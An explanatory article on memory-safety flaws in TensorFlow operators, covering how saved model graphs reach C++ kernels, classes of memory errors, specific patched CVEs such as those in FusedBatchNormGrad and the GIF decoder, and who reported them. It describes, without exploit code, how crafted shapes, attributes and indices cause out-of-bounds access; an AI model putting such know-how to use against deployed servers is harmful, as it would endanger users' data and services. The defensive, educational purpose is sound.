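# Memory-safety flaws in TensorFlow operators that crafted models can reach

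## How a model file sets native code running

TensorFlow is an open-source library for building, training and running machine-learning models, which Google released in November 2015. A saved TensorFlow model describes a calculation. To run the model, the library works through this description and calls a compiled function for each step, such as multiplying matrices or resizing an image. Most of these functions are native code, meaning machine instructions that the processor runs directly. They are written in C++, a language that does little to stop a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory.

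The TensorFlow project published 370 security advisories in 2021 and 2022. Most concern functions that crashed or corrupted memory when they received malformed arguments, and whoever writes a model file chooses many of those arguments. A model can therefore pass bad values to faulty native code without opening a file, contacting a server or starting a program. People disagree about how much this adds to the danger of running a stranger's model, since the project's security document already equates untrusted models with untrusted code.

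### A graph of four nodes

*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes a computation as a directed graph. Each node applies an operation, which is a named computation such as "add" or "matrix multiply", and the values that flow between nodes are tensors.

A tensor is an array whose elements all have the same type. In TensorFlow's *Introduction to Tensors*, a tensor's shape is the list of its dimensions, its rank is the length of that list, and its size is the product of the dimensions. A list of five numbers has shape [5] and rank 1. A table with three rows and two columns has shape [3, 2] and rank 2. A single number has an empty shape and rank 0.

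The small graph below uses ZeroOut, the teaching example in TensorFlow's *Create an op*, a guide for programmers who want to add their own operations. ZeroOut copies a list of numbers and sets every element except one to zero.

| Node | Operation | Inputs | Attributes | Who supplies the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Placeholder | none | 32-bit integers, rank 1, any length | the user, on every run |
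| z | ZeroOut | x | preserve_index = 3 | the author |
| c | Const | none | value = 10 | the author |
| y | Add | z and c | 32-bit integers | the author |

If a user sends [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], ZeroOut produces [0, 0, 0, 2, 0] (positions count from 0) and Add turns that into [10, 10, 10, 12, 10].

The 3 in the second row is an attribute, a setting that the model's author fixes when placing the operation in the graph. Unlike an input, it can't change from run to run. Data types are usually attributes too, so a single Add operation can handle both integers and fractions.

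The model's author therefore chooses nearly everything: which operations run, how they connect, the 3 and the 10. The user chooses the numbers in x and, because the author left the length open, how many there are. If the author is honest, the model is usually called benign, and an attacker can attack only through x. A dishonest author can replace the Placeholder with a second Const, so that ZeroOut receives values the author chose no matter what the user sends.

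### What the file contains

TensorFlow stores a model on disk as a SavedModel, which is a directory. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* shows one for MobileNet, an image classifier. The file saved_model.pb holds the graph. The variables folder holds the values that training produced, in MobileNet's case for 83 trainable variables and 54 others. An assets folder holds extra files such as vocabulary lists, and a small file holds hashes that identify the contents.

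Besides the graph, saved_model.pb contains a set of signatures. A signature is a named entry point that specifies the type and shape of each input and output tensor. A shape can leave a dimension unspecified so that a user can send one image or fifty. TensorFlow's command-line tool prints such a dimension as −1.

Most authors write their models in Python. TensorFlow traces the Python function, records the operations the function performs, and saves those, so a SavedModel contains no Python code.

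TensorFlow's *node_def.proto* file defines each node in the saved graph as a short record containing a name, the name of an operation, a list of inputs, an optional choice of device and a table of attributes. The constant 10 from the example is stored as the "value" attribute of the Const node. Constants are therefore in the graph file itself, while trained variables have their own folder.

In TensorFlow's *tensor.proto*, a stored constant has separate fields for its type, shape and contents, and the contents may be raw bytes or a flat list of numbers. The format doesn't ensure that the shape matches the amount of content, so the code that reads the record has to compare them. It can't simply require them to be equal, because in one version of the record a list with a single number stands for a whole tensor filled with that number. A few dozen bytes on disk can therefore validly describe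 a tensor with a million elements.

### From the node to `Compute`

For the node z, the file has the string "ZeroOut" rather than machine code, so the program that loads the model must already contain a function for that string.

TensorFlow links operations to native code through registration. A programmer who adds an operation first registers its interface, which includes its name, inputs, outputs and attributes, with optional limits on the attributes' values. The programmer then registers one or more kernels. A kernel is the C++ or GPU code that carries out the operation on one kind of device, so an operation may have separate kernels for CPUs and GPUs, and sometimes for different number types.

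When TensorFlow prepares the node z, it looks for a registered definition whose name matches the node's "op" field, as TensorFlow's *op_def.proto* specifies. It chooses a device, finds the kernel for that device and data type, and constructs a kernel object, whose constructor reads the attributes. In the guide's version of ZeroOut, the constructor fetches preserve_index and returns an error if it is negative.

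When the graph runs, TensorFlow keeps a count for each node of the earlier nodes that haven't finished. When the count reaches zero, the node joins a queue, and the device runs its kernel by calling a C++ method named `Compute`. This process involves little machinery, and a second paper on the system, *TensorFlow* (2016), reported a rate of about 2,000,000 do-nothing operations per second.

`Compute` takes one argument, a context object through which it reads its inputs and writes its outputs. ZeroOut's `Compute` fetches the input tensor, allocates an output of the same shape, checks that `preserve_index` is less than the input's length, fills the output with zeros, and copies in the input element at that index.

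The length check can't move into the constructor because the model's author sets the attribute, the user's input determines the length, and TensorFlow doesn't have both until the model runs. Without the check, a user who sends two numbers to a model with preserve_index = 3 causes the kernel to read and write a fourth element that doesn't exist, even if neither the author nor the user meant any harm.

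### Checks that come earlier, and how calls avoid them

`Compute` is not the only place where TensorFlow can catch a bad argument, but the other places are leaky.

In shape inference, a shape function registered with the operation's interface works out the output's shape from the input shapes without running the operation. It can also reject invalid inputs. For instance, ZeroOut's shape function could require an input of rank 1, meaning a list of numbers. But some shapes are unknown until the user's data arrives, and a shape function has to accept those inputs. The guide's rank-1 check accepts an input of unknown shape and treats it as rank 1.

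TensorFlow runs shape functions in graph mode but not in eager mode. In graph mode it has the whole graph before it starts, so it can infer shapes, skip nodes that contribute nothing to the result, and use an optimiser named Grappler to rewrite the rest to run faster, for example by computing constant parts in advance. In eager mode, the default in TensorFlow 2, Python calls one operation at a time and gets each result back immediately, which makes programs easier to debug, as TensorFlow's *Introduction to graphs and tf.function* explains. Eager mode therefore also skips any checks inside the shape functions, and TensorFlow's security document recommends against using it to serve models.

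The Python interface can also check arguments. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the layers of a typical framework: kernels at the bottom, then automatically generated bindings that let Python call them, then the documented functions that programmers are supposed to use. The documented functions sometimes check their arguments before calling the bindings, which do no checks of their own. Anyone can call the bindings directly through a module named `tf.raw_ops`, and an operation called this way is a raw operation.

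A saved graph also bypasses the Python layer. If a Python function rejects negative sizes in plain Python before calling an operation, the SavedModel contains the operation but not the check. Only the kernel's own checks run however the operation is reached.

### Why C++, and what C++ doesn't check

TensorFlow's developers chose C++ for the core library "for portability and performance", according to the 2016 *TensorFlow* paper. The same source code had to run on Linux, Mac OS X, Android and iOS, and on several CPU architectures and Nvidia GPUs. Many kernels rely on Eigen, a C++ library that generates parallel code for CPUs and GPUs.

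Speed matters because a kernel's inner loop may run hundreds of millions of times. Comparing each index with the array's size can slow such a loop noticeably, and C++ doesn't add that check. Reading the tenth element of a five-element list raises an error in Python, whereas C++ code computes where a tenth element of the array would be and accesses that memory. Eigen has its own checks on element access, but they are debugging aids that ordinary release builds omit. C++ also leaves it to the programmer to check that a pointer points at something, that the memory behind it still belongs to the same object, and that the result of a multiplication fits in the integer that receives it.

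### Finding an element in memory

Memory is a single row of numbered bytes, so TensorFlow has to store the elements of a three-dimensional tensor in one sequence. It uses row-major order, in which increasing the last index by one moves to the next element in memory.

TensorFlow's introduction to tensors has an example of shape [3, 2, 5] that contains the numbers 0 to 29 in order. Adding one to the last index moves one element along. Adding one to the middle index moves 5 elements along, and adding one to the first index moves 2 × 5 = 10. The position of element [i, j, k] is therefore

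position = 10i + 5j + k

For element [2, 1, 3] this gives 20 + 5 + 3 = 28, and the number stored there is indeed 28. Each element is a 32-bit integer and takes up 4 bytes, so element [2, 1, 3] begins 4 × 28 = 112 bytes after the start of the tensor's buffer, the block of memory set aside for its contents. For any tensor of rank 3 and shape [d₁, d₂, d₃] the rule is

address = start + (bytes per element) × (i × d₂ × d₃ + j × d₃ + k)

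The arithmetic doesn't use the first dimension, d₁, so it works equally well for a first index of 2 or 2,000. Detecting that 2,000 is out of range requires a separate comparison.

The buffer in this example has 30 × 4 = 120 bytes, numbered 0 to 119. Suppose a kernel uses the shape [3, 4, 5] by mistake, perhaps because it took the shape from another tensor without checking that the two matched. A step in the first index now moves 20 elements instead of 10. Element [1, 2, 0] is now at position 20 + 10 + 0 = 30, which starts at byte 120, the first byte past the end. Element [2, 3, 4] is at position 40 + 15 + 4 = 59, which starts at byte 236, 116 bytes past the end. A loop over the whole wrong shape visits 60 positions, half of them outside the buffer.

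A bad index can do the same even when the shape is valid. In Python, an index of −1 means the last element, but in the formula above, a first index of −1 followed by zeros gives position −10, which is 40 bytes before the buffer begins.

Depending on what the program put there, the memory at such an address could be unused, or it could hold part of another tensor or a pointer that other code is about to use.

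### The kinds of failure

An **out-of-bounds read** reads memory outside the buffer, as in the example above. If those bytes reach the model's output, the user may receive data from someone else's request. The bytes may also reveal where the program's code is in memory, which helps attackers carry out a second attack.

An **out-of-bounds write** changes memory outside the buffer. Usually this corrupts data or causes a crash later. But an attacker with enough control over where the write lands and what it contains can replace an address that the program will jump to, and so choose what code runs next. This is difficult, and some writes don't allow it at all.

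In a **use after free**, a program keeps using memory after releasing it. TensorFlow counts the references to each tensor's buffer and releases the buffer when none remain, so code that keeps the buffer's address without holding a reference can use the buffer after its release. By then, the memory may belong to a new tensor. Reading it can expose data, and writing to it can corrupt data.

These three kinds of failure are the ones that expose or corrupt memory. Any of them may instead just crash the process if the operating system never gave it the address.

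The next three normally only stop the process. A **null dereference** is the use of a pointer that holds the address zero, where operating systems deliberately keep nothing, although such a pointer plus a large enough offset can reach real memory. Integer **division by zero** stops the process, at least on the x86 processors in most servers; floating-point division by zero gives infinity or "not a number" and the program continues. A **CHECK failure** is a deliberate abort of the whole process, which happens when a CHECK statement in TensorFlow's source code finds that a condition the programmer believed would always hold is false. Kernels can instead test a condition with a macro named `OP_REQUIRES`, which returns an error to the caller if the test fails and leaves the process running. Many crashes would have been ordinary error messages if the programmer had used `OP_REQUIRES` instead of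 CHECK.

A crash still matters if the process is a server that other people depend on, because an attacker who can repeat the crash can keep the server down. This is a denial-of-service attack.

**Integer overflow**, which happens when a number is too big for its integer type, doesn't fit in either group because the harm depends on what the program does with the wrong number. An example kernel in TensorFlow's guide to new operations passes the number of elements in its input to a function that accepts only a 32-bit integer, so it first checks that the number is no more than 2,147,483,647. Without that check, a count of 4,294,967,306 would lose its upper bits and arrive as 10. Code that reserved space for 10 elements and then wrote all 4,294,967,306 would write out of bounds. Other overflows produce a negative size, which may fail a CHECK and stop the process before anything worse happens.

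### Finding flaws and keeping track of them

Researchers find most such flaws by fuzzing, which means running code on many generated inputs and keeping the ones that crash it. IvySyn, a tool that Christou and colleagues built, wraps the `Compute` methods of TensorFlow's kernels and varies their arguments without changing the arguments' types. It monitors three signals that the operating system sends to a failing process, which correspond roughly to a bad memory access, an arithmetic fault such as division by zero, and a deliberate abort.

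Fuzzing alone can miss a read that goes a few bytes past the end of a buffer, because the process often keeps running. AddressSanitizer, a compiler tool, detects such errors by adding a check to nearly every memory access and surrounding each buffer with off-limits memory. On the first bad access, it stops the program and reports the kind of error, whether the access was a read or a write, and its size in bytes. The program runs at perhaps half its normal speed, so the tool is suited to testing rather than everyday use.

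Once the project confirms a flaw, it publishes an advisory numbered in the form TFSA-year-number. Most advisories also have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that companies can tell which of their systems need an update. Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVEs for memory-safety issues in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022.

A CVE usually comes with a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. The scorer rates how an attacker would reach the flaw, how hard the attack is, what access and user help it needs, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula then turns these ratings into the score. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical. The ratings involve judgement, especially for a flaw in a library, where the scorer has to imagine the program that uses it. Two organisations sometimes give the same flaw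 quite different scores.

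## How a wrong shape or attribute becomes a memory error

Most of the published flaws occur because a programmer left out a comparison. A kernel receives several tensors and settings that should be consistent with each other, and C++ code computes memory addresses from them without checking that they are. The missing comparison may be between two sizes, between a size and zero, or between an index and the end of an array. The TensorFlow project has patched all the cases below. Several public databases reprint its advisories, sometimes with their own classifications.

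### Inputs whose sizes disagree

Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of an image so that its values have a standard average and spread. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and the deeper layers of a model may have hundreds. To train such a model, TensorFlow computes gradients, the rates at which the model's error would change with each input value. An operation named FusedBatchNormGrad computes them for batch normalisation.

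The operation takes five main inputs. `x` holds the images, and `y_backprop` holds the gradients that arrive from the next layer, one for each value in `x`. Both have rank 4, with dimensions for image, height, width and channel. The other three inputs are lists of scales, means and variances. TensorFlow's documentation page *tf.raw_ops.FusedBatchNormGrad* states as fact that each list has one number per channel.

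The kernel relied on that fact without testing it. *Optimize FusedBatchNormGrad on CPU device*, by the Google engineer Zhulenev (2019), made the code faster. TensorFlow's source from that date opens with five checks: `x` and `y_backprop` must have rank 4, and the three lists must have rank 1. None of the checks compares one tensor's size with another's.

The code then treats each rank-4 tensor as a table with one column per channel. In the branch for models whose mean and variance no longer change, it takes the number of columns from the length of the mean list and divides the number of values in `x` by that to get the number of rows. For example, a two-by-two-pixel colour image has 12 values, which make 4 rows and 3 columns. The kernel reads `y_backprop` as a table of the same shape without checking how many values it holds. If it holds fewer than 12, the kernel reads past the end of its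 buffer.

This flaw is CVE-2021-41223. *GHSA-f54p-f6jp-4rhr* (2021), a copy of the advisory in OSV, a database of open-source flaws, describes an out-of-bounds heap access and classifies it as a read. The heap is the memory from which a program takes buffers as it runs. The advisory doesn't explain the cause, but *SB2021110532*, a bulletin from the security company Cybersecurity Help, attributes the flaw to inconsistent tensor shapes. The repaired kernel returns an error unless `x` and `y_backprop` have the same shape and each list has one element per channel. TensorFlow shipped the repair in version 2.7.0 and in updates to the three releases before it.

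RaggedTensorToTensor had a similar gap, although the sizes are harder to see. A ragged tensor is a table whose rows have different lengths, such as a set of sentences. TensorFlow can store the values end to end in one list and use a second list, the row splits, to mark where each row begins and ends. For the rows [7, 8], [ ] and [4, 5, 6], the values are [7, 8, 4, 5, 6] and the row splits are [0, 2, 2, 5]. Row 0 runs from position 0 up to position 2, row 1 is empty, and row 2 runs from position 2 up to position 5. RaggedTensorToTensor pads the short rows to make an ordinary table.

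The kernel loops over the row splits and, for each row, looks up where that row starts in the output in a second array. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2021-29560 Detail*, the code uses the same index for both arrays. But the arrays depend on different arguments, so a caller can make the row splits longer than the array of output positions. The lookup then reads past the end of the shorter array, and the kernel calculates with whatever number it finds there. Comparing the two lengths before the loop prevents this.

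The same omission turned up in convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image or a video:

- The code behind the Conv3DBackprop operations went through three tensors in parallel on the assumption that they had the same shape, according to the security tracker of a Linux distribution, in Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29520 log*.
- Conv2DBackpropFilter computed how large the filter ought to be and then read and wrote that many elements, even if the real tensor had fewer (Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29540 log* has the details).

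The pooling operation AvgPool3DGrad relied on its gradient tensor having first and last dimensions similar to those of the original input. *CVE-2021-29577*, from CSIRT-NBU, the incident-response team of Ukraine's central bank, describes this flaw.

All of these kernels except RaggedTensorToTensor compute gradients, which is probably not a coincidence. In ordinary training, TensorFlow adds the gradient operations and feeds them tensors from the forward pass, so the sizes agree. A programmer who tests a gradient kernel only by training models with it will never see a mismatch. But a model's author can put a gradient operation directly into a graph and choose all its inputs, and a Python programmer can do the same through `tf.raw_ops`.

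### Empty tensors

A tensor of shape [0, 3] is valid. It is a table with three columns and no rows, and ordinary programs often produce such tensors, for instance when a filter removes every example from a batch. It passes a check for rank 2, and two tensors of this shape pass a check that their shapes match, so a kernel that can't handle empty tensors needs a separate check for them. TensorFlow allocates no memory for an empty tensor, so its buffer pointer is null.

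CTCBeamSearchDecoder is an operation for speech recognition. A model gives every letter a probability at each moment of a recording, and the decoder searches for the text that best fits these probabilities. *CVE-2021-29581* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the kernel did not check whether its input was empty, so an empty input made it read from a null buffer, which crashes the process. Checking that the input has at least one element before the first read prevents the crash.

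An empty tensor could cause an out-of-bounds memory access in FractionalAvgPoolGrad. Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each block of neighbouring values with their average. Fractional pooling lets the blocks differ in size, so the image can shrink by a ratio such as 1.5. The gradient kernel spreads each output gradient back over the input values in its block. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2021-37651* (2021), the kernel didn't check that the input was non-empty, so it could build an empty matrix and then access it at positions calculated for a non-empty one.

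Unlike the null-buffer flaw in the speech decoder, this one can reach memory that belongs to something else. INCIBE classifies it as an out-of-bounds write, while the *CWE-125* list in GCVE, another public database, includes it among out-of-bounds reads. Both labels fit because the kernel reads each value already in the matrix, adds a share of the gradient, and writes the result back.

A dimension of zero can also be used as a divisor. FusedBatchNorm, the forward counterpart of the gradient operation above, divided by the last dimension of `x`, which the caller controls. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29555 log* lists the effect as denial of service. The division stops the process before the kernel reaches any bad address.

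### A list where the kernel expects one number

Some models store real numbers as small integers to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer might represent a value between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning −1 and 255 meaning 1. QuantizedAdd adds two tensors of such integers. Each comes with two more tensors that give the lower and upper ends of the range it represents, and both of these should be single numbers (rank 0).

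The advisory for CVE-2022-35967 reports a segmentation fault, a crash from an invalid memory access, when one of these range tensors has a rank other than 0. The kernel got the lower end of the range by reading element 0 of the tensor's buffer. A rank-0 tensor always has that element. A list of one number has it too, so the code worked despite the wrong rank, but with an empty list the kernel read an element that didn't exist. The fix requires all four range tensors to have rank 0.

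Other kernels fetch a single number through a helper function named `scalar`, which contains a CHECK that the tensor has exactly one element, so the same mistake causes an abort instead of a bad read. SobolSample, which generates points that cover a region evenly, also assumed that its three inputs were single numbers without checking that they had rank 0. In CVE-2022-35935, an input of the wrong shape caused a CHECK failure that stopped the process.

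Shape inference has had rank flaws too, although one of its jobs is to reject bad shapes. An advisory reprinted by the security company Intruder describes such a flaw in the operations that call cuDNN, Nvidia's neural network library. The shape-inference code for these operations assumed certain ranks for three inputs and accessed invalid memory when the ranks were different.

### Indices out of range

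In all the cases so far, the kernel could have caught the problem by checking shapes alone. But when a tensor's values are used as indices into another array, an access can be out of bounds even if every shape is valid.

The candidate samplers are an example. A model that predicts the next word may have to choose among hundreds of thousands of words, and comparing the right answer with every wrong one at each training step is slow. A candidate sampler picks a small random set of words to compare it with. It also calculates how likely it was to pick the right answer, so that training can correct for the sampling. The attribute `range_max` gives the vocabulary size, and the input tensor `true_classes` holds the right answers as word numbers.

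One of the samplers keeps an array of word weights, indexed by word number. If `range_max` is 1,000, the valid indices are 0 to 999. The kernel didn't check the word numbers in `true_classes` against this limit, so any number at or above `range_max` caused a read past the end of the array (CVE-2022-41880). The fix returns an error if any value in `true_classes` is negative or not below `range_max`.

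Shape inference could not have caught this even in graph mode, because a tensor that contains 5,000 has the same shape as one that contains 5. If the model takes its labels from users, an attacker can trigger the error without having written the model.

### Attributes the kernel doesn't support

Kernels read attributes once, in the constructor, where checking them takes almost no time, but programmers still failed to check some. The forward operations for fractional pooling, FractionalAvgPool and FractionalMaxPool, have an attribute `pooling_ratio` with four numbers, one for each dimension of the input (image, height, width and channel). Pooling makes sense only for height and width, so the first and last numbers must be 1.0.

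According to the advisory for CVE-2023-25801, other values caused a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. The memory allocator may have given the block to other code between the two releases. Either way, the second release can damage the allocator's records of which blocks are in use. Versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1 fix the flaw.

A wrong pooling ratio probably causes memory errors through incorrect sizes, as a wrong tensor shape does. The kernel computes each output dimension by dividing the input dimension by its ratio, but the pooling loops merge only rows and columns and process all of a pixel's channels together. With a channel ratio of 2, each output pixel would have half as many channels as the input pixels combined into it.

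Only the model's author sets this attribute, so a user who sends images to an honest model can't trigger the flaw.

### Memory that the kernel never wrote

Memory allocators usually return a block with its old contents still in it, because clearing it takes time. A kernel that allocates an output tensor must therefore write every element. If it skips some, those elements contain whatever was previously stored in that memory, which can expose the same kinds of data as an out-of-bounds read.

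CVE-2021-37679 is a flaw of this kind in nested calls to `tf.map_fn`, a function that applies another function to each element of a tensor. TensorFlow stores the intermediate ragged results in a general-purpose container, then converts them back by joining many pieces into one output. *CVE-2021-37679* (2021), from Luxembourg's incident-response centre CIRCL, records that the conversion code didn't check that the inner shapes of the pieces matched. If the output has room for three numbers in each row but one piece has only two, the kernel copies the two, and the third place keeps its old contents.

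The advisory demonstrates this with two results that should have been identical, but the last row of one contained data from the heap. The same code could also lose data when the pieces differed in another way.

CIRCL lists the flaw as an out-of-bounds read, but the leftover data is already in the output's own buffer, and the kernel doesn't copy it from anywhere. AddressSanitizer won't detect the flaw because every access stays inside a valid buffer, and ordinary fuzzing misses it because the process doesn't crash. The fix compares the inner shapes and returns an error if they differ.

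### A product too large for 32 bits

A Full HD frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. With three channels per pixel it contains

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values.

A signed 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. A clip's total is the number of frames times 6,220,800, so it first exceeds that limit at 346 frames.

| Frames | True number of values | What a signed 32-bit integer holds |
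|---|---|---|
| 345 | 2,146,176,000 | 2,146,176,000 |
| 346 | 2,152,396,800 | −2,142,570,496 |
| 691 | 4,298,572,800 | 3,605,504 |

The C++ standard doesn't define the result of a signed overflow. In practice the processor usually keeps the lowest 32 bits of the product and treats the top one as the sign, which amounts to subtracting 2³² = 4,294,967,296 from the true number:

2,152,396,800 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,142,570,496.

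Adding this number to a buffer's start address gives an address more than two billion bytes before the buffer. If code passes the number to a function that expects an unsigned 64-bit size, the function receives about 18 quintillion.

TensorFlow had this flaw in its decoder for animated GIFs (CVE-2023-25667). The advisory reports a crash and gives the example of a Full HD screen recording of at least 346 frames. At 25 frames a second, that is about 14 seconds of video, which a user could easily upload without meaning any harm. An attacker doesn't need to control the model, as long as it accepts animated GIFs, because the number of frames and their dimensions come from the GIF file.

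Multiplying with 64-bit integers prevents the overflow for any clip that fits in a computer's memory. Checking for a negative result would not catch every overflow, as the last row of the table shows. At 691 frames, the true product exceeds 2³², and the stored number is positive again but smaller than the number of values in a single frame. A kernel that sized its buffer from that number and then wrote the whole clip would overrun the buffer by more than four billion bytes.

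Some integer overflows never produce a bad address. GCVE's *CVE-2021-29584* is also classed as an integer overflow, but the oversized product fails a CHECK while TensorFlow is building a new shape, which stops the process.

### Checks that return an error and checks that abort

Nearly all the repairs above consist of one or more `OP_REQUIRES` statements near the top of a kernel. `OP_REQUIRES` takes a condition and an error message. If the condition is false, it records the error in the kernel's context object and executes a C++ `return`. TensorFlow finds the error when `Compute` finishes, stops running the graph and passes the message to the caller. A server can report the failure to one user and keep serving the rest, whereas a failed CHECK ends every request at once.

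The 2019 source of FusedBatchNormGrad has both kinds of check in one function. The five rank checks use `OP_REQUIRES`. Further down, a CHECK tests the attribute `data_format`, which specifies whether the channels are the last dimension or come before height and width. When the mean and variance are fixed, the kernel supports only the channels-last order. According to a comment above the CHECK, Python code currently does the necessary conversion. This is true for programs that use the normal Python interface, but a graph assembled by hand may not include the conversion, and then the `data_format` setting in one node could abort the whole process.

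One advantage of CHECK is that it works from anywhere. `OP_REQUIRES` returns only from the function that contains it. If that function is a helper, control goes back to `Compute`, which has to inspect the context object for an error.

The kernel for BandedTriangularSolve, an operation that solves certain systems of linear equations, checked its inputs with a helper named `ValidateInputTensors`. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29612* (2021), the helper had no test for empty tensors, and the kernel never checked whether the helper had recorded an error. When one of the existing tests failed, the kernel therefore carried on with the invalid tensors. The repair had to add the missing test and make the kernel check the status after the helper returned.

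A CHECK in that helper would have stopped the process before any invalid memory access. For a server, a crash is worse than an error message but far better than a write to the wrong memory. TensorFlow also uses DCHECK statements, which behave like CHECK in debugging builds but do nothing in the builds people normally install, so they only help developers during testing.

### Why the same omission kept coming back

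An operation's registered interface can't express a rule such as "these two inputs must have the same shape". A programmer can check the rule in the shape function, but eager mode skips that function, and documenting the rule doesn't enforce it. To enforce it on every call, the programmer has to check it in the kernel, and in each kernel separately if the operation has different ones for CPUs and GPUs.

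Programmers also notice missing rank checks much sooner than missing size checks. C++ code that takes a rank-4 view of a tensor triggers a CHECK failure if the tensor has another rank, so a programmer who forgets the rank check soon sees a crash with a message identifying the problem. A missing size comparison has no visible effect as long as the inputs are well formed. This may be why the old FusedBatchNormGrad had five rank checks and no size comparison.

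Copying spread the gaps further, because copied code lacks the same checks as the original. An older file in the same project contains the kernels that came before the fused ones. Its gradient kernel first checks that the input has rank 4, with the error message "input must be 4-dimensional". FusedBatchNormGrad uses the same check and message for both `x`, which is the input, and `y_backprop`, which isn't. This suggests that someone copied the block and changed the variable name but not the message.

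Repairs were just as local. Two families of kernels show how a fix in one place left its neighbours open.

| Advisory | Operation | Missing check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-29583 | FusedBatchNorm | lists have one element per channel | May 2021 |
| CVE-2021-29555 | FusedBatchNorm | last dimension is not zero | May 2021 |
| CVE-2021-41223 | FusedBatchNormGrad | sizes of the inputs agree | November 2021 |
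| CVE-2021-29578 | FractionalAvgPoolGrad | lists of block boundaries are long enough | May 2021 |
| CVE-2021-37651 | FractionalAvgPoolGrad | input is not empty | August 2021 |
| CVE-2022-41897 | FractionalMaxPoolGrad | lists of block boundaries fit the input | November 2022 |

The batch-normalisation kernels share a source file. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, says in *CVE-2021-29583* that the forward kernel didn't compare the lengths of its scale, offset, mean and variance lists with the number of channels. Version 2.5.0 fixed this, but it didn't fix the same missing check in the gradient kernel, which takes three lists of the same kind. OSV lists 2.5.0 and 2.5.1 among the versions affected by the November flaw.

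Both gradient kernels for fractional pooling lacked a check on the lists that give the boundaries of the pooling blocks. Four blocks need five boundaries, since each block runs from one boundary to the next. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29578 log* reports that FractionalAvgPoolGrad didn't check whether the lists had enough elements for the gradient tensor, and GitLab's *CVE-2021-29578* (2021) dates the entry to May of that year. The advisory about empty tensors in the same kernel followed three months later. FractionalMaxPoolGrad, which differs mainly in sending each gradient to the largest value in its block, didn't check its own lists until late 2022. The security company Miggo's *CVE-2022-41897* describes the fix as an `OP_REQUIRES` that compares the sizes of the lists with the dimensions of the input.

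Some advisories explicitly link a flaw to an earlier one. One from November 2022 describes its subject as another instance of CVE-2022-35935, the SobolSample flaw, in which the operation still assumed that its inputs were single numbers. Another does the same for CVE-2022-35991, in which TensorListScatter, which distributes the rows of a tensor over a list, hit a CHECK failure when the rank of its `element_shape` input was too high. The later advisory says that the new instance occurred in eager mode, so the original fix had missed one way of calling the operation.

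The project's developers also found groups of these flaws by accident. While making GPU operations give the same result on every run, they discovered through their tools that several operations didn't validate their input shapes. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-41206* (2021) lists six code changes as the fix. Depending on the operation, the possible effects ranged from CHECK failures to reads and writes on the heap. The developers published the group as one advisory with one CVE number, without inputs that reproduce the individual flaws. A count of CVEs can therefore be lower than the number of kernels that needed a new check.

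## The advisories from 2018 to 2023 and who found the flaws

The TensorFlow project's security page lists each advisory's number, title, affected versions and reporter in a table. The table has 432 numbered rows and one unnumbered row for an out-of-bounds read in version 1.4 and earlier. The most frequent reporters were a laboratory at Brown University and security teams at the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Qihoo 360.

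| Year | Numbered advisories | Most frequent reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | Tencent, 6 |
| 2019 | 2 | Baidu and Google, 1 each |
| 2020 | 34 | Qihoo 360, 27 |
| 2021 | 200 | Qihoo 360, 92 |
| 2022 | 170 | Brown University, 42 |
| 2023 | 20 | Qihoo 360, 15 |

About six in seven of the advisories date from 2021 and 2022. More people had started looking for flaws, and TensorFlow's code probably didn't get much worse in those years. Of the 108 advisories that came with version 2.5.0 in May 2021, 102 list no earliest affected version. This suggests that most of the flaws were old, although it may only mean that nobody tested old releases.

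The advisories are numbered in batches, one for each release that carried fixes. An advisory's date therefore reflects when the flaw was fixed, and someone may have found it months earlier.

| Release with the fixes | Date | Advisories | Most frequent reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.0 | May 2021 | 108 | Baidu, 74 |
| 2.6.0 | August 2021 | 58 | Qihoo 360, 44 |
| 2.7.0 | November 2021 | 34 | Qihoo 360, 21 |
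| 2.8.0 | February 2022 | 59 | Google, 30 |
| 2.9.0 | May 2022 | 25 | Brown University, 15 |
| 2.10.0 | September 2022 | 59 | Brown University, 24 |
| 2.11.0 | November 2022 | 27 | Singapore Management University, 10 |

### The reporters

Tencent's Blade Team reported the flaws in all six advisories of 2018 and in the unnumbered one. Five of the six concern code that reads files: GIF and BMP images, checkpoints (saved training values), a configuration file and the input to a model converter. The sixth concerns an outdated compression library.

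In 2020 Qihoo 360's AIVul Team began reporting many flaws in operations. The team appears in 27 of the list's 34 rows for that year. Ten of those 27 also mention variant analysis, a search for the same mistake in similar code after someone reports it. TensorFlow's own developers probably did this analysis.

The AIVul Team and Baidu, mainly through its X-Team, reported the flaws in 176 of the 200 advisories from 2021. The list credits AIVul with 92 and Baidu with 86, counting the two they share in both totals. Baidu's reports came mostly in the May batch, while AIVul's were spread over all three releases.

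The sources were more varied in 2022. Brown University's Secure Systems Lab reported 42 flaws, Google's own staff found 39, the AIVul Team reported 20 and Singapore Management University 18. The University of Virginia and the Beijing Institute of Technology reported 11 and 10. These figures are minimums, because six rows name only "multiple authors". In 2023 the AIVul Team was again the main source, bringing its total to 154, more than a third of the list.

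### How they searched

The list doesn't record how anyone found a flaw, but some of the reporters have described their methods.

The most detailed account comes from Qihoo 360. *ConFL* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer that the company's AI Security Lab built with researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper's authors include Tian Yu and Xuan Wang, who are almost certainly the Yu Tian and Wang Xuan whom the advisories credit.

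ConFL addresses a limitation of random fuzzing. Most random arguments fail a kernel's first checks, so the code behind those checks never runs. One of the paper's examples is BoostedTreesCalculateBestFeatureSplit, an operation that chooses how to split the data in a decision tree. The size of one of its tensors must agree with a separate setting. The researchers' random inputs broke that rule, and the error message referred to a quantity that wasn't among the operation's parameters.

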